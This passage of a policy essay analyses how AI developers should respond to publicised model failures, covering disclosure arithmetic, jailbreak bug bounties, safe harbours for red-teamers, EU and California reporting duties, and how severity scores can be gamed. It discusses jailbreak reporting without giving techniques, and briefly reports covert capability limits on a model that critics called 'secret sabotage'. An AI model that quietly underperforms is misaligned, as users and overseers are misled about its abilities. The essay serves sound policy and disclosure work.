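Suppose the campaigner goes looking for serious failures anyway. The public may benefit, depending on who else knows about the fault and how fast the developer acts. Imagine a hidden fault that a few criminals already use, doing 2 units of harm a day, and that would otherwise go unnoticed for 30 days, for a total of 60. A campaigner finds it on day 5 and publishes it. Copying then raises the harm to 20 a day until the developer acts t days later, so the total is

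5 × 2 + 20t = 10 + 20t

If the developer acts within two and a half days, the total is less than the 60 it would have been without the campaigner. It is 30 with a one-day deadline and 150 if the response takes a week. A private report lowers these totals to 12 and 24, because nobody copies the attack.

Publishing a fault would do only harm if criminals hadn't already found it and wouldn't have found it soon. A rule that leads campaigners to look for serious failures is therefore most useful when a product is widely used, has many hostile users and can be repaired quickly. It is worst when the fault is obscure and the developer can't fix it quickly.

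### Paying for reports and protecting testers

A harm-based rule already makes private reporting more attractive. Under a rule that responds only to publicity, a campaigner with a serious failure gets 11 by posting it and nothing by reporting it. If the developer acts on harm, it removes the feature either way, and posting adds only the 1 that the campaigner gets from the failure itself. A bounty then needs to be only slightly above 1, rather than above 11, to make reporting the better choice.

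The hobbyist gives up more by keeping quiet, since most of that 8 comes from showing off. If the hobbyist has to stay silent for good, the bounty must exceed 8. But if the hobbyist can publish after the repair and values that at 6, a bounty of just over 2 is enough.

Bounties have been modest in total. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people attacked one of Anthropic's safeguards in more than 300,000 chats, and four teams shared $55,000. Participants averaged about $160 for nearly 900 chats each, so most must have joined for reasons other than money. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, according to its post *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

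The conditions attached to a bounty may matter more than the amount. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes for biological and similar weapons require confidentiality agreements with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Researchers who refuse to sign have no safe way to report to the developer, and many publish on X.

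Anthropic set up its cyber programme after the suspension. Unlike the weapons programmes, which pay researchers but deny them credit, it pays nothing but lets them take credit for their work. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Hobbyists probably prefer these terms, though consultants who test models for a living may not.

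Testers also need protection from the developer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues pointed out that the usage policies of leading AI companies forbid much of what safety researchers have to do, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. The paper proposed that companies offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the company's disclosure rules. Companies would also offer a technical safe harbour that protects these researchers' accounts, for example by letting an independent body approve researchers in advance or by offering a proper appeal.

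For the security consultant in the earlier example, an even chance of a ban raised the cost of a session from 0.9 to 2.9, and the prize needed to justify one from 4.5 to 14.5. A safe harbour brings both back down without costing the developer money. It shouldn't change much for an anonymous hobbyist, who had little to lose from a ban. Because an attacker could claim to be a researcher, the protection has to depend on conduct the developer can verify, such as reporting before publishing and leaving other users' data alone.

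Longpre and a larger group followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which called for standard flaw reports with clear rules for testers, developer-run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

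Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for this, modelled on CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled software flaws since 1988. It would grade each report, alert every affected developer at once and let the finder publish after a limited delay. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond, and some may prefer not to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that a written record of a known risk could later help someone sue the company.

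### Duties set by law

Laws can make a response rule more believable by taking away some of the provider's choice. Under Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". This duty depends on a suspected breach, so a widely shared screenshot doesn't trigger it by itself. But the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and excludes most public chatbots and image generators. The European Commission also proposed in late 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

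Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that the research organisation METR hosts, suggests how a company might prepare, including reporting deadlines that depend on an incident's severity.

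California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law does not require anybody to withdraw a model. Its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and includes, for example, a catastrophe that a model helped to cause, or the theft of a model's weights that results in injury or death. Rude chatbot replies, fake satellite pictures and most jailbreaks would not qualify.

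Another part of SB 53 may be more useful here. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million per violation for not following it. If a developer put its response rule into that framework, breaking the rule would be illegal. A million dollars is very little for these companies, but a public finding that one had broken its own rules could do more damage. The developer could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

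Probers also learn nothing about a developer's resolve when the law requires a recall, just as they could learn little about Anthropic's resolve from the order against Fable 5.

### How a rule can fail

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time on skills that the tests leave out.

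Under a response rule, probers will work on whatever triggers a withdrawal, and developers will work on whatever the rule counts. Anthropic's scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so a convincing fake of a bombed hospital would get no score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see something similar in Anthropic's reporting programmes, where the cyber channel is open but the weapons channel is restricted. They attribute this difference to outside pressure, since the risk from weapons is no smaller.

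The discoverability axis gives campaigners a more direct way to influence the result. A technique scores 0 on this axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the maximum score if it is already public, so a campaigner can raise the total by posting the jailbreak. The higher score describes the risk correctly, because a public technique is more dangerous, but using the score to trigger a response gives people a reason to publish. A developer could avoid this by scoring every private report as if the technique would be public within a month, which is often a reasonable forecast anyway.

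Scores are also open to dispute. Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim in June to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Kovacs reported that the company's wider review of recent use found no sign of anyone getting truly dangerous content. Parties who disagree about whether a jailbreak took place are unlikely to agree on its breadth. Developers have a reason to score jailbreaks low, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals. A company's leaders would have to sign any decision to overrule the experts, and published statistics would include it.

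A rule can survive a fair number of errors and still deter the campaigner. If the developer wrongly treats a share e of mild failures as serious, then

r = 0.05 + 0.95e

and r passes 0.4 only when e is above 37%. So the score needn't be very precise. A developer that errs on the side of caution in one mild case out of five has an r of 0.24, and the campaigner still stays away.

Withdrawals ordered from outside also raise r toward the campaigner's limit. If a government forces a withdrawal after a share f of the failures after which the developer would have kept the feature, f replaces e in the formula. When both happen, r is 1 − 0.95(1 − e)(1 − f). With e and f at 20% each, r is 0.39, barely below the limit, and at 25% each it is 0.47.

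Officials have not so far followed anything like a severity scale. Kahn reported in July that the universal jailbreaks British testers found in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared at least as severe as the one that led to the controls on Fable 5, yet no similar order against OpenAI followed. A developer's rule can't make r predictable while the government's part of it is this hard to guess. CNAS has proposed that officials reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before choosing a response. This would help more than any refinement of the developers' own scores. Developers might have more influence with officials if they agreed on one standard, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* suggests that the three largest have at least discussed who might set it.

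The developer may also break its promise. Ridicule is hardest to bear over the failures that a developer should ignore under a good rule, such as a chatbot that recommends eating rocks. Each time the developer gives in, e rises, and so does everybody's estimate of e. Giving in would probably do more damage with a public rule than without one, because observers can no longer assume the developer thought the fault was serious when it had already classed it as mild.

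AI companies do change their policies under criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic reversed the limits soon after the model's launch, when AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The critics may well have been right, and a hidden limit could not have shaped expectations as a published rule does. But the reversal shows how quickly a company can abandon a policy. Anthropic also dropped a published commitment, its unilateral promise to pause development, in the February 2026 version of its scaling policy. The Future of Life Institute has since urged it to reverse changes in that version.

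A company needs to be able to correct a bad rule, so it shouldn't promise never to change one. It could instead promise 60 days' notice of any change. A campaigner who wanted the rule changed would then have to keep up the pressure for two months, and few viral failures stay in the news that long.
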